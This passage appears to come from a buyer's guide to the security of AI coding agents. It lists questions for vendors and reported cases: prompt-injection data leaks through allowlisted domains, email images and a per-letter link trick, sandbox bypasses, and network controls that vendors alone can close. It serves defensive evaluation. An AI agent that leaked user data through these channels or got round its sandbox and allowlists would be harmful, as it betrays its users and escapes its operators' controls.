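- Which injection leaks do you treat as vulnerabilities? When Zenity reported the Jira leak, Cursor called it a known issue and advised customers to limit MCP servers to trusted content.
- Can a stranger receive data at any address on your default allowlist? In January 2026, Willison reported that PromptArmor had got files out of Anthropic's Claude Cowork by the same upload route that Rehberger had reported in October.
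- Who removes old addresses from that list? In 2025, Salesforce's agent still trusted a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it and received the leaked data.
- Can anything the agent writes load outside images, even outside the chat? In May 2026, researchers showed that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user a message whose images leaked data when opened.
- If two of your restrictions overlap, which one applies? In *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled*, a reply on Cursor's forum confirms that the sandbox replaced the command list, although the settings screen suggested that both worked.
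- Can a project run code before the user approves anything? Datadog found that Codex and Claude Code allowed this once the user had trusted the project.
- Will you tell us when a restriction fails? SecurityWeek reported a Claude Code sandbox bypass that Anthropic had fixed without an advisory. Cognition's *Overview* promises incident notices to Enterprise customers, so a smaller customer should ask whether it would get one.
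- Who reads security reports, and how soon do you decide? Cline left Khan's report unanswered for more than five weeks, and an attacker later used the flaw.

A vendor that answers "it depends on your settings" should be able to name the setting, its default and who can change it.

### What only the vendor can close

A customer can't set a firewall rule on a machine it doesn't control. In *Network team allowlist*, a team that wanted to stop Cursor's hosted agents from leaking data tried the desktop sandbox's configuration file, which had no effect. Someone replied on the forum that the agents run on Cursor's machines and suggested contacting support or sales. Cursor now documents a network setting for hosted agents, but even its strictest mode allows connections to Cursor's own services and to code-hosting providers, where strangers can open accounts.

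Anthropic restricts that channel more in hosted Claude Code. It sends GitHub traffic through its own relay, which blocks programmatic requests about repositories that aren't attached to the session. Customers can't build this themselves, because the relay sits between Anthropic's machine and GitHub.

The web-page tool in the Claude chat app had a similar leak, even though Anthropic had stopped it from visiting addresses that the model made up. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul got around this restriction with a site that had a link for each letter, so that Claude spelled out the user's name by following the links. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links in pages it had fetched. A customer could have kept private data out of the chat, but couldn't have changed how the tool chose its links.

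A team can gain more control by running a vendor's agent on its own machines, but it then has to enforce network policies itself. When a customer runs Devin this way, Cognition sends each session's network policy to the customer's system but installs no firewall rules. Even a "mandatory" policy therefore blocks no traffic until the customer builds something to enforce it.
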